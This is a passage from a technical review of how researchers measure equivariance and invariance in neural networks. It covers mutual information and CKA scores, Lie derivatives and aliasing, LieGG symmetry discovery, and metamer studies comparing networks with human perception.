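Schlesinger and colleagues drop the search for a particular kind of map. They ask only whether the representation of the original determines that of the transformed copy, and the reverse. Let Y be the representation of a randomly chosen input and Y' that of its transformed copy. The entropy H(Y) measures in bits how uncertain Y is. For example, it is 3 bits if Y has eight equally likely values and 0 if Y never changes. The mutual information I(Y; Y') is the amount by which knowing Y' reduces that uncertainty. Normalized mutual information (NMI) divides it by the average of the two entropies:

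NMI = 2 · I(Y; Y') / (H(Y) + H(Y')).

The score is 0 if the two representations are independent, and 1 if each determines the other exactly.

A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance. If the layer is equivariant, then Y' = t'(Y). The transformations form a group, so t' has an inverse, which turns Y' back into Y. Each representation therefore determines the other, and the score must be 1.

The reverse does not follow, because a network that gives a different output for every test image will score 1 however it responds to rotation. A lookup table can always match the two sets of outputs. Even if the test covers every possible input, so that Sun's condition guarantees a consistent map, the map may be too complicated for any later layer to use. Lenc and Vedaldi required t' to be simple for this reason.

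In a small experiment that shows how the score works, Schlesinger and colleagues applied two standard filters to all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels, then simplified the results so that many images produced the same output. The Laplacian filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbors on all sides, scored 1 for rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The Sobel-X filter, which responds to changes in brightness from left to right, scored 1 for 180 degrees but only 0.195 for 90 and 270 degrees.

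The half turn reverses left and right, so it rotates the Sobel-X output and flips its sign. A score that allowed only for rotation of the output would report a large error here. For a quarter turn, however, the filter does lack the necessary information. Horizontal stripes don't change from left to right, so apart from effects at the edges, the filter gives them the same output as a blank image. A quarter turn makes the stripes vertical, and the filter then responds strongly to them but still not to the blank image, which is the failure that Sun's condition describes.

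### Why mutual information fails in real layers

The experiment worked because many images shared an output. The simplified Laplacian output had 486 possible values, and pairing originals and copies at random gave a mutual information of 0.8 bits, far below the 7.3 bits for the correct pairs. Without the simplification, there were 45,707 values, and random pairs gave 14.4 bits. With no filter, every output was unique, and random and correct pairs both gave the full 16 bits.

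Activations in a real layer are close to this extreme, because two different images almost never produce identical values. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, describes how this affects the mutual information between a network's input and one of its layers. With continuous inputs, the mutual information is infinite for many common activation functions. If the only possible inputs are the N images in a dataset, most networks give every image its own representation, so the mutual information is log N whatever the network has learned. By the same argument, the NMI between originals and copies would be 1 for almost any layer, equivariant or not.

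Sorting the activations into bins makes the value finite but dependent on bin width. The estimate is zero when the bins are so wide that all images fall into one, and it returns to log N when they are so narrow that each image has its own. At widths in between, the estimate mainly reflects how tightly the representations cluster.

More sophisticated estimators need too much data. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that no reliable lower bound estimated from N samples can be larger than about log N, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the amount of information to be established. Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) found that no estimator was best overall, and that the simple ones that work well with small samples failed on raw high-dimensional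 data.

### Comparing pairwise similarities

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing layers of different networks. CKA compares how alike the inputs are to each other in each set of representations. One first subtracts the average representation from each set. Let K be the table of dot products between all pairs of originals, and K' the same table for the transformed copies. Then

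CKA = Σ K_ij · K'_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ K'_ij²),

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs i and j. This is the version with a linear kernel; others replace the dot product with a different measure of similarity.

Suppose three images have the one-number representations −1, 0 and 1. If a transformation changes these to 1, 0 and −1, the product of each pair of values stays the same and CKA is 1. If it changes them to 0, −1 and 1, CKA is 0.25. In both cases the new values still determine the old ones, so NMI would be 1.

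As with NMI, a CKA value below 1 can rule out exact equivariance, but only if t' is a rotation or reflection of the feature space. Such a map preserves every dot product, so K and K' are identical and CKA must be 1. A value of 1 shows only that the two tables are proportional for the inputs tested. It does not show that the same rule would hold for other inputs or that it is the rule the designer wanted, and it does not distinguish invariance from equivariance, since both give 1.

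Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score that ignores every invertible linear map, as CCA does, gives the same result for all layers with at least as many units as there are inputs, which makes it useless for comparing them. *SEIS* uses CCA but largely avoids this problem by treating positions as the features and each channel of each image as an observation. With 64 images and 512 channels, it has 32,768 observations, although channels from the same image are not independent.

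Because CKA tolerates a narrower range of re-encodings, it can be low even when no information is lost. For example, a layer that computes (2·x1, x2) is exactly equivariant to swapping the inputs, but the map from (u, v) to (2v, u/2) stretches one feature and shrinks the other. If x1 and x2 are uncorrelated and have equal variance, CKA is 8/17, or 0.47. The drop was larger in Schlesinger and colleagues' filter experiment, where randomly relabeling the Laplacian's outputs without merging any lowered CKA from 1 to 0.04 but left NMI at 1.

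They defend the restriction by pointing out that for groups such as the rotations, one can always choose coordinates in which t' is a rotation or reflection. But a trained network need not use those coordinates, and CKA depends on which coordinates it uses. The defense holds for exactly equivariant tanh networks of the kind Shahverdi and colleagues cover, because the hidden maps can only reorder units and flip their signs. With ReLU, these maps can also rescale units, as in the example above. Schlesinger and colleagues assume that t' is approximately a rotation or reflection in networks trained with augmentation, and that any departures from this largely cancel when they compare two networks with the same architecture.

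CKA can also stay high when information is lost, as it did when interpolation damaged the images. Keeping only some positions of a feature map raised one network's true equivariance error from 0.134 to 0.217, but CKA stayed at about 0.999.

Schlesinger and colleagues used CKA to compare ordinary networks trained with and without rotated data, training each network ten times. The tasks included recognizing images, colorizing them, and predicting fluid flow. Augmentation raised CKA in the last layer for most tasks but not for colorizing, perhaps because color depends more on texture than on position. Each comparison is between networks of the same design, so this is reasonable evidence that augmentation makes the response to rotation more regular. It does not show whether the layers became more invariant or only re-encoded the rotation more consistently.

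The number of test images also affects CKA. The simplest estimate includes each image's similarity to itself, which biases the result upward. Schlesinger and colleagues use a standard correction for this, but Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that if one also samples only some of a layer's units, the corrected estimate can be arbitrarily low even for perfectly aligned representations.

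Xiong and colleagues instead study the squared distance between the two similarity tables, which does have an unbiased estimator. The estimator's error shrinks with more inputs and units, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. Unlike CKA, this distance changes when all the activations are rescaled, so comparing different layers with it would again require a yardstick.

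## Measuring the response to very small transformations

Fitted maps and CKA compare a network's responses before and after a transformation of a chosen size, such as a quarter turn. Another approach is to measure how fast the response changes under a very small transformation. This removes the need to choose a size and lets the whole network's error be split into one contribution per layer. The same calculation can be reversed to search for transformations that a network has learned to ignore.

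### The Lie derivative

Suppose a network should be equivariant to rotation. Rotate the input by an angle s, run the network, and rotate the output back by s. If the network is equivariant, the result is the same for every s, so its rate of change at s = 0 is zero. This rate is called the Lie derivative:

Lf(x) = d/ds of t'_−s(f(t_s(x))), taken at s = 0.

Here t_s transforms the input by an amount s, and t'_−s undoes the effect this should have on the output. If the output should be invariant, there is nothing to undo, and the Lie derivative is the ordinary derivative of f(t_s(x)).

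As a one-dimensional example, take a network that has to report the position x of an object on a line. Moving the object by s should raise the answer by s. Suppose the network actually reports f(x) = x + 0.1 · sin x. Moving the object and then subtracting s from the answer gives

x + s + 0.1 · sin(x + s) − s = x + 0.1 · sin(x + s),

and the rate of change of this at s = 0 is 0.1 · cos x. At x = 0 the answer moves 10 percent too far, and at x = π/2 it moves by the right amount.

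Gruver, Finzi and colleagues turned this rate into a score in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. The local equivariance error is

LEE(f) = average over x of ‖Lf(x)‖² / (number of outputs).

In the example, cos² averages 1/2 over a full cycle, so the error is 0.01/2 = 0.005. A network that always outputs 7 has an error of 1, because 7 − s falls at a rate of 1. But if the task required an invariant output, the same network would have an error of 0, so an untrained network whose output is nearly constant can do well on this kind of score.

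Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients during training, also computes the Lie derivative. It treats the sequence (rotate the image, run the network, rotate the output back) as a function of the number s, and carries the derivative through each operation at s = 0. This avoids choosing a small step size, but the result still depends on how the program interpolates between pixels. If three neighboring pixels have the values 2, 4 and 10, straight-line interpolation has a slope of 2 on one side of the middle pixel and 6 on the other. Petrini and colleagues avoided very small warps because their score similarly depended on interpolation.

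### Dividing the error among the layers

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule. For a network with two parts, f1 followed by f2,

L(whole)(x) = Lf2(f1(x)) + J2 · Lf1(x),

where J2 is the matrix of derivatives of f2, which describes how f2 passes on a small change in its input. With more layers, the total is a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the layer's own error, after the later layers have amplified or reduced it. The bound that Berndt and Stühmer proved has a similar form, but it uses the most that each layer could amplify an error, whereas the chain rule uses the amplification that occurs at x.

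Gruver and colleagues compare layers by the size (norm) of each term. These sizes need not add up to the size of the total, because the terms can cancel. Suppose the position network computes f1(x) = 2x and then f2(u) = u/2. The whole network returns x, so it has no error. But if each layer's output should move by s when its input does, the first layer's output moves twice as far as it should, an error of 1, and the second's moves half as far, an error of −1/2. The chain rule gives a total of −1/2 + 1/2 · 1 = 0, while the sizes of the two terms add up to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

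The split also depends on how f1's output is assumed to move. If it is assumed to move by 2s, neither layer has any error. For image-like features, the method assumes that they shift or rotate just as the image does. Schlesinger and colleagues point out that this is wrong for steerable networks, whose channels mix as the image rotates, and the method reported errors for such networks even when they were exactly equivariant.

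In a classifier, each layer's term is a vector with one entry per class, which is awkward to compute directly in common software. The researchers instead estimate the term's squared size by taking its dot product with each of 100 random vectors, squaring the results, and averaging them.

### Aliasing

Equivariance to shifts often fails because of aliasing, in which detail too fine for a grid turns into false coarse detail. A row of M pixels can represent waves with up to M/2 cycles. Keeping every second pixel of a 16-pixel row leaves 8 pixels, which can represent only up to 4 cycles. If the original row contained a wave with 6 cycles, the 8 remaining values are exactly those of a wave with 2 cycles.

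If the original picture moves right by 1 percent of its width, this false 2-cycle wave moves left by 3 percent. Undoing the shift moves the wave left by another 1 percent, so it ends up 4 percent from where it started. In an equivariant layer, the wave would return to its starting place.

After a shift of one original pixel, the false wave has peaks where it should have troughs. After a shift of two original pixels, which is one pixel on the smaller grid, the wave looks correct again. It has moved 3/8 of the width to the left instead of 1/8 to the right, but the result is the same because the pattern repeats every half width. Tests that shift the image only by whole pixels of the smaller grid can therefore miss aliasing.

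Gruver and colleagues prove an exact formula for the error. For a shift along one axis, it is

‖L‖² = (2π)² · Σ H_n² · (a(n) − n)²,

where H_n is the strength of the wave with n cycles and a(n) is the number of cycles it appears to have on the new grid, with a minus sign if it appears to move backward. Waves that fit the new grid have a(n) = n and contribute nothing. In the example, a(6) = −2, so the last factor is (−8)² = 64.

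Activation functions can cause aliasing even though they leave the grid unchanged. Squaring a wave with 3 cycles produces a wave with 6. A grid of 8 pixels can represent the original wave but is too coarse for the squared one, which appears as a false wave with 2 cycles. ReLU also creates finer waves by cutting off the negative half of a smooth one. Fractional shifts reveal this aliasing, but shifts by whole pixels of the layer's own grid do not, because the activation function acts the same way on every pixel.

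Removing fine detail before it can alias reduces the equivariance error, as expected if aliasing is the cause. In Schlesinger and colleagues' experiment, blurring the feature map before subsampling removed more than three quarters of the error that subsampling added. The vision transformer that Michaeli and Soudry designed for fractional shifts enlarges each feature map before applying the activation function, then filters out the fine detail and shrinks the map again. With these extra steps, training the larger version took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the unmodified network.

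### What the study of image networks found

Gruver and colleagues used the layer split on pretrained image networks. In the main text they report using 100 ImageNet test images for this analysis, but in an appendix they report that the plotted values average over 20. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and activation functions. In vision transformers and in Mixers, which replace attention with fully connected layers, the largest contribution came from patch embedding. This first step turns each patch of the image into a vector using a convolution computed once per patch, so with patches 16 pixels wide it shrinks the grid 16-fold in each dimension at once. The other nonlinear layers, including attention, contributed about equally to the rest of the error.

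In ResNet50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts. This supports the view that aliasing is a general cause, since a defect specific to shifts probably wouldn't produce the same pattern. But because the terms can cancel, a layer's share doesn't show how much repairing that layer would reduce the total error.

The researchers then computed the error of 410 whole networks for shifts, rotations and shears (slanting the image). More accurate networks had lower errors for all three. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than transformers or Mixers, and some transformers were more equivariant than many convolutional networks. The researchers' explanation is that all these networks contain layers that cause aliasing, and a large, well-trained network of any kind can learn to compensate for it.

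Training affected the error more than design did. Blurring before downsampling lowered the error of ResNet50, but larger models, more data and newer training methods reduced it more. One of the newer methods relies heavily on blending pairs of training images and pasting pieces of one into another, which has no obvious connection to shifts. Networks were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on medical images of tissue and retinas. This gap was about as large for convolutional networks as for transformers.

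Confidence may explain part of the correlation with accuracy, as it may for Deng and colleagues' effective invariance. The outputs in the study are class probabilities, which respond weakly to any change when they are near 0 or 1. In a two-class network, the probability p changes at p(1 − p) times the rate of the underlying score. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a confident network can have a much smaller Lie derivative even if its scores are no steadier. But confidence is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the researchers found a similar one when they counted how often a 10-pixel shift changed the predicted class.

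### Later results on images and sound

These rankings date from 2022, and later tests with other kinds of shift were less favorable to transformers. Shifman and Weiss used their nearest-picture test to compare a plain vision transformer with convolutional networks of similar accuracy. After a random one-pixel shift, the nearest picture stayed the same for 71 percent of images with the transformer, 76 percent with ResNet50, and 83 percent with a small ConvNeXt. The gap was narrower among more accurate networks, where the transformer DINOv2 was only slightly behind the large ConvNeXt.

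The type of shift may explain part of the disagreement. Michaeli and Soudry found that a plain vision transformer lost more accuracy than several transformers with convolution-like features under worst-case crop shifts of up to six pixels. But it did better than the unmodified versions of those networks under fractional shifts of up to one pixel. The Lie derivative concerns the smallest shifts, where plain transformers seem to do relatively well.

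Imamura, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) also applied the method to audio in *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network*. They studied a network that separates a song into vocals, bass, drums and other sounds. It had trained on audio with 32,000 samples per second, and they wanted to predict how much worse it would do at 8,000 or 16,000, so they used a tiny change in the sampling rate as the transformation. Since the error varied greatly with the scale of the output, they divided the size of the Lie derivative by the size of the output and took the logarithm.

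Errors measured over the whole network were lower, not higher, in networks that lost more quality at the new rates. The researchers then examined the mask predictor, which estimates how much of each component of the sound belongs to each source. Three ways of scoring this part all gave higher errors for networks that lost more quality. The simplest takes the Lie derivative of the mask predictor alone. So the equivariance error of a whole network can be a poor guide to its performance if the error that matters arises in one part. The evidence comes from a single architecture, in which the researchers varied only the initial width of some filters. It suggests that a score based on very small transformations can predict the effect of a large one, since 8,000 is a quarter of the training rate.

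### Finding the transformations a network ignores

The Lie derivative requires the researcher to name a transformation. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, reverse the problem and search for transformations that leave the output unchanged. They describe a small linear transformation by a matrix A, called a generator, which moves the input from x to x + s · Ax. The output then changes at the rate

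∇f(x) · Ax,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient, the list of the output's derivatives with respect to each input. The network ignores the transformation if this rate is zero for every input in the data. Each input therefore gives one linear equation for the entries of A.

For example, let f(x) = x1² + x2², whose gradient is (2·x1, 2·x2), and call the entries of A a11, a12, a21 and a22.

1. The input (1, 0) gives 2 · a11 = 0.
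2. The input (0, 1) gives 2 · a22 = 0.
3. The input (1, 1) then gives 2 · (a12 + a21) = 0.

Both diagonal entries must be zero, and the other two must be opposites, such as −1 and 1. That matrix moves (x1, x2) in the direction (−x2, x1), at a right angle to the line from the origin. Repeating the small movement rotates the point around the origin, so the method finds rotation without anyone specifying it.

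A trained network rarely satisfies the equations exactly. LieGG therefore puts their coefficients in the polarization matrix, which has one row per input, and applies singular value decomposition. This gives a set of generators and, for each one, a singular value that measures how strongly the output responds to it. A value near zero indicates an invariance. The symmetry variance is the square of the smallest singular value divided by the number of inputs. For a network with one output, it equals the local equivariance error for the generator that changes the output least. If the true symmetry is known, the symmetry bias is its distance from the generator found.

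The researchers first tried LieGG on a network trained to compute a function of two five-dimensional vectors whose value does not change when both vectors rotate together. The method recovered the ten independent rotations in five dimensions. The generators were accurate even when the training set was small, but more data made the network more invariant to them.

Images are harder because a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, so A would have 614,656 entries. LieGG therefore looks only for linear transformations of the picture plane, which need four numbers and include rotation, scaling and shearing but not shifts. It also blurs the images, because the theory assumes smooth changes. For fully connected networks trained on rotated digits, the best generator was close to a rotation, but in a two-layer network it also included some scaling and shearing. In a six-layer network with four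 times as many weights, it was closer to a pure rotation, though neither network was fully invariant. Across networks of different shapes, those with a lower symmetry variance tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.49, but some equally accurate networks had learned the symmetry differently.

LieGG looks only for invariance. When Schlesinger and colleagues gave it a network whose output was exactly equivariant to rotation, it found no symmetry. Hu, Li and Lin (2024), in *Symmetry Discovery for Different Data Types*, remove this restriction by adding a second unknown matrix, B, for the output. They solve

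∇f(x) · Ax = B · f(x)

for A and B together, where ∇f(x) is now a matrix with one row per output. Setting B to zero gives the equation for invariance again.

A symmetry found in this way may come from the data rather than the task. Hu and colleagues give the example of two bodies of equal mass orbiting each other. If the center of mass is at the origin in the data, each body's position is always the negative of the other's. Some transformations that mix the two positions then look like symmetries but have no physical meaning. The researchers exclude them by requiring each transformation to act on each body separately.

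### Large and discontinuous changes

A large rotation is a chain of small ones, so if the Lie derivative were zero for every possible input, the network would be equivariant to rotations of any size. In practice, researchers compute it only for the inputs in a dataset. If these are all upright, the score doesn't measure how the network responds to rotating an image already rotated by 40 degrees. This is less of a problem for the rotated digits used to test LieGG, which already cover every angle. Small changes can also add up. If a probability falls by half a percentage point per degree, it falls by 22.5 points over 45 degrees.

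Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, tested whether learned invariance extends to larger transformations. They trained networks to recognize slightly transformed 3D objects from sets of points, then tested them on larger transformations than they had seen in training. A small transformer performed well on larger rotations and changes of scale, and fairly well on larger shifts. The accuracy of DeepSets, a simpler network that processes each point separately before combining them, fell almost to chance on larger shifts, though it was already the least accurate network within the training range. The transformer's attention pattern hardly changed when an object rotated. Attention can depend on the dot products between points, which stay the same under a rotation of any size, so an invariance based on them need not be limited to the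 angles seen in training. A derivative measured at small angles would not distinguish this invariance from one that holds only for small rotations.

Some changes cannot be built from small steps. *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (Otto, Zolman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a search like LieGG reveals only the part of a symmetry group that can be reached continuously from no change. This part includes rotations but not mirror reflections. For example, for two points (p1, p2) and (q1, q2), the quantity p1·q2 − p2·q1 stays the same when both points rotate together, so its Lie derivative for rotation is zero everywhere. But reflecting the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) from left to right gives (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which changes the quantity from 1 to −1. Replacing one word with another also has no intermediate steps, so neither method can test it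 directly.

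## Finding inputs that a network cannot tell apart

LieGG can find transformations that nobody specified in advance, but only small linear ones that leave the output unchanged across a whole dataset. A more general search looks for any input that produces the same response as one reference image, rather than for a transformation. Researchers call such inputs metamers, a term from the study of color vision. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because they have the same effect on the human eye's three types of color sensor.

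### How the search works

Let f(x) be the representation of a reference image x at a chosen layer, and x' the image that the search is adjusting. The usual loss is

loss(x') = ‖f(x') − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

The search, also known as representation inversion, has four steps:

1. Record the layer's activations for the reference image.
2. Fill a second image with random noise.
3. Compute how the loss depends on each pixel of the second image, and change every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The network's weights stay fixed.
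4. Repeat step 3 until the loss is close to zero.

For example, if f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 and the reference is (1, 3), the target is 4. Starting from (0, 0), the search raises both numbers equally and stops at (2, 2). Starting from (5, 1), it lowers both equally and stops at (4, 0). The search never changes the difference between the two numbers, because the response doesn't depend on it. Similarly, image properties that don't affect a network's response tend to stay as they were in the starting image.

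In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used this search to compare networks with people. They started from noise to avoid favoring any class of object.

Gradient descent can fail to find a good match, so the researchers accepted a metamer only if it passed two checks. First, its activations had to match those of the reference far better than the activations of two random training examples match each other. They used this baseline because some units are active for almost every image, so even unrelated images can have correlated activations. They measured the match by ordinary correlation, rank correlation and signal-to-noise ratio, and a metamer had to pass on all three. Second, the network had to put the metamer in the same class as the reference. For networks trained without labels, they added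 a simple classifier for this check.

The researchers used only stages where all the branches of a network come together, so that a match there would also hold in every later layer. Earlier layers don't have to match, and usually don't.

### Whether people recognize the results

If a network ignores only what people ignore when they name an object, people should be able to name the object in every metamer. Feather and colleagues did not require a metamer to look identical to its reference. That test would have been too strict for networks trained on a single task, because people can see many differences that are irrelevant to naming an object, such as in its exact position.

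The study tested ten image networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger collections. About 20 people in each experiment saw natural images and metamers and assigned each to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time. For two speech networks, 20 people listened to two-second clips and chose the word spoken in the middle of each clip from a list of 793, so guessing would almost never be right.

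People recognized the metamers from early stages, which looked much like the reference images. Recognition fell with depth to near chance at the latest stages, although the networks still classified the metamers as well as they did natural images. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's mistakes had no reliable pattern. Speech metamers from late stages also sounded like noise.

Poor matching does not explain these results. The correlation between the two sets of activations was generally close to 1, and the remaining variation did not predict which metamers people recognized. Running the search differently changed how the metamers looked, but people still recognized few of them.

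The researchers also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Like people, the other networks generally failed to recognize the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet50. Across 219 stages of the image networks, recognition by other networks closely tracked recognition by people. If the task required a standard network's invariances, or if all artificial networks shared them, the other networks should have recognized its metamers. Many of these invariances are therefore specific to that network.

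People might also have invariances that differ from one person to the next. Nobody can check this directly, because the search needs full access to the system's responses and their gradients. Feather and colleagues argue that a system can recognize objects without such individual invariances, since some changes in training and design removed many of them.

### What made metamers more recognizable

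Training without labels, called self-supervised training, did not help much. Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised networks, including SimCLR. Some had more recognizable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition still approached chance by the final stage. Self-supervised training rewards invariance to particular alterations of an image but does not prevent other invariances. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not help either.

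Adversarial training made the metamers of every image network tested more recognizable than those of its standard counterpart. At each step of this training, a program looks for a small change to the image that pushes the network toward a wrong answer, and the network then learns to give the right answer anyway. Random changes of the same size did not make the metamers more recognizable. In the speech networks, altering the cochleagram, a description of sound modeled on the inner ear, worked better than altering the sound wave.

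Even so, people did not fully recognize the late-stage metamers of any network. The 16-way choice also makes the metamers seem more recognizable than they are, because a badly distorted image may still contain enough clues to rule out most of the categories.

Resistance to adversarial changes does not seem to explain how recognizable a network's metamers are. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted adversarial changes equally well. One filtered out fine detail before subsampling, to reduce aliasing. The other began with fixed filters modeled on the visual cortex and added noise to their responses during training. The version with less aliasing had much more recognizable metamers, mainly at intermediate stages.

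An earlier experiment also shows the effect of adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) started from a photograph instead of noise and altered it to match a target photograph's representation in the layer just before the classifier. With a standard ResNet50, the result still looked like the starting photograph, although its representation nearly matched the target's. With an adversarially trained ResNet50, the result looked like the target, even when the target's class was not in the training data.

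They then limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph. The search could still bring the standard network's representation close to the target, but it could do the same for the adversarially trained network only when the limit was much larger than the changes that network had been trained to resist. Adversarial training therefore helps against changes well beyond the small ones used in training.

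### One point in a huge set

The main objection to this method is that each search finds a single point in an enormous set. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, give a formula for the number of independent directions in which one can change an input slightly without changing the response:

free directions = d − r.

Here d is the number of input values and r is the rank of the matrix of derivatives, which is the number of independent ways the response can change. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The last layer of features in ResNet50 has 2,048 units, so r is at most 2,048, and at least 148,480 directions are free. Any network that compresses its input this much must have a vast number of metamers, so their number matters less than which changes they involve.

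Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample this set evenly. Their main finding still holds, because a single valid metamer that people cannot recognize is enough to prove that the network ignores something people need for recognition. Uneven sampling is a bigger problem when comparing networks, since one network might look worse than another only because the search reaches its unrecognizable metamers more easily.

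The loss affects which metamers the search finds. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, point out that studies had reached opposite conclusions about whether late layers have human-like invariances, and trace the disagreement mainly to the loss. Many researchers add a second term:

loss(x') = ‖f(x') − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖ + λ · R(x').

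The number λ sets the weight of the extra term R. Nanda and colleagues compared three choices of R. With R = 0, the search only matches activations. The second penalizes fine-grained noise and so favors images that look natural. The third, which they introduced, rewards metamers that look different from the reference.

They scored each network by the percentage of metamers that looked more like the reference image than like the noise the search started from. To judge this for many networks, they used LPIPS, an automatic measure of how similar two images look to people. The table gives some of their results.

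| Network | No extra term | Natural look favored | Different look favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, standard | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, adversarial | 63 | 79 | 0.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.3 | 41 | 1 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet, standard | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet, adversarial | 51 | 46 | 14 |

The adversarially trained VGG16 seems to share some invariances with people in the middle column and almost none in the others. The three losses test different things. The loss that favors a natural look tests whether the search can find a metamer that resembles the reference. In principle it always can, since the reference image matches itself. The loss that favors a different look tests whether any metamer looks wrong to people, and for almost every network, nearly all the metamers found with it did. The plain loss favors neither, so it gives whatever metamer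 the search happens to reach.

Nanda and colleagues recommend the plain loss for comparing networks, because the other two losses tend to make all networks look good or all look bad. The starting noise made little difference to their results. A score from the plain loss is still an average over only the metamers that one algorithm finds.

The percentages in the table are probably too low. With metamers made using the plain loss, people matched those of the adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet50 to the reference 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for LPIPS. For the adversarially trained VGG16, the rates were 39 percent for people and 4 percent for LPIPS. LPIPS separated standard networks from most adversarially trained ones, so it is more useful for detecting large differences between networks than for measuring how recognizable their metamers are.

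With the plain loss, architecture also mattered. The adversarially trained VGG16 resisted attacks almost as well as the ResNet18, but its metamers were far less recognizable. Strong hand-designed augmentation did not help networks without adversarial training. The best results came from combining adversarial changes with self-supervised training in a network with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

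### Drawing many realistic inputs

One way to see more of the set is to draw many inputs from it. In *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019) trained a second network to generate images one pixel at a time, given the representation at a chosen layer. Each run produces a different image consistent with that representation. Earlier methods trained a network to produce one best reconstruction, which was a blurry average of the possible images.

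For photographs and house numbers, images drawn from the first convolutional layer were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Images drawn from the second layer varied in fine detail, and those from the fully connected layer varied much more, though they kept the colors of the photographs. For handwritten digits, even the final class scores preserved the style and slant of the writing, although the classifier was 99.6 percent accurate.

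These results look much more reassuring than noise-like metamers, but the two are compatible. The generator learned from real images, so it produces similar images and would almost never produce noise, even noise with exactly the right representation. It shows what the network discards among realistic inputs, while the search from noise also covers inputs that the network will probably never encounter. The generator method requires a new generator for every layer, and any fault in the generator can look like a property of the network.

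### Distant inputs and inputs shared by several networks

One method from 2025 addresses the problem by searching as far as possible from the reference image, while another from the same year narrows the search to what several networks ignore.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze. It searches for images that keep one unit's activation about the same as for a reference image but differ from that image as much as possible, either in their pixels or in the representation at an earlier layer. An image generator turns lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the lists whose pictures best meet both goals and varies them to produce the next batch. The method needs no gradients, so it also works when the experimenter can only record responses, as with neurons in a living brain.

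The researchers applied the method to 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet50, such as the one for cups. The reference for each unit was an image that activates it very strongly. The images they found were farther from the reference in pixel distance than two ordinary ImageNet photographs typically are from each other. They were also farther from it than rotated, shifted or rescaled copies of the reference, yet they changed the unit's activation much less than the most extreme of those copies did. The activation still fell by 34 percent on average, so the units were only partly invariant to these changes.

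When the method maximized the difference in the pixels, it mainly changed brightness and contrast. Maximizing the difference in a middle layer changed texture and color, and maximizing it in a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. This gives a fuller description of a unit than scores for transformations chosen in advance.

Twenty-five people then sorted such images into 12 categories. They recognized the adversarially trained network's images better at every level, but its advantage shrank when the difference was in deeper layers, because its images became less recognizable while the standard network's became more recognizable. This differs from the trend for metamers, so the two methods measure different things. A metamer has to match a whole layer, whereas Stretch-and-Squeeze fixes only one unit's activation. An image can keep the cup unit active and still change the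 network's answer if the bowl unit becomes more active.

The decline with depth also depended on the type of adversarial training. It occurred in networks trained with a limit on the total size of the change to an image. When training instead limited the change to each pixel, other networks recognized the images equally well or better as depth increased. Because the image generator had learned from natural images, it also steers the search away from noise, as the natural-look term in the loss does.

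Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, took the second approach. They adjusted one image to match the reference in three or four networks, switching networks every ten steps. Suppose one network does not respond to changes A and B, and another does not respond to B and C. An image that matches the reference in both networks can differ from it only by B. If most of the peculiar invariances belong to single networks, matching several networks should remove them.

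Metamers from single convolutional networks quickly became unrecognizable with depth, but those shared by several largely remained recognizable in late layers, whether or not the networks had adversarial training. On average, other networks recognized 42 percent of late-stage metamers, compared with under 20 percent in most earlier experiments. This supports the conclusion of Feather and colleagues that what makes metamers unrecognizable is mostly specific to each network. It does not show that any one network is more human-like than they found, since each network still has all the metamers it does not share. The comparison with earlier experiments is also loose, because the late stage here was 80 percent of the way through each network, while recognition in those experiments was worst at the very end.

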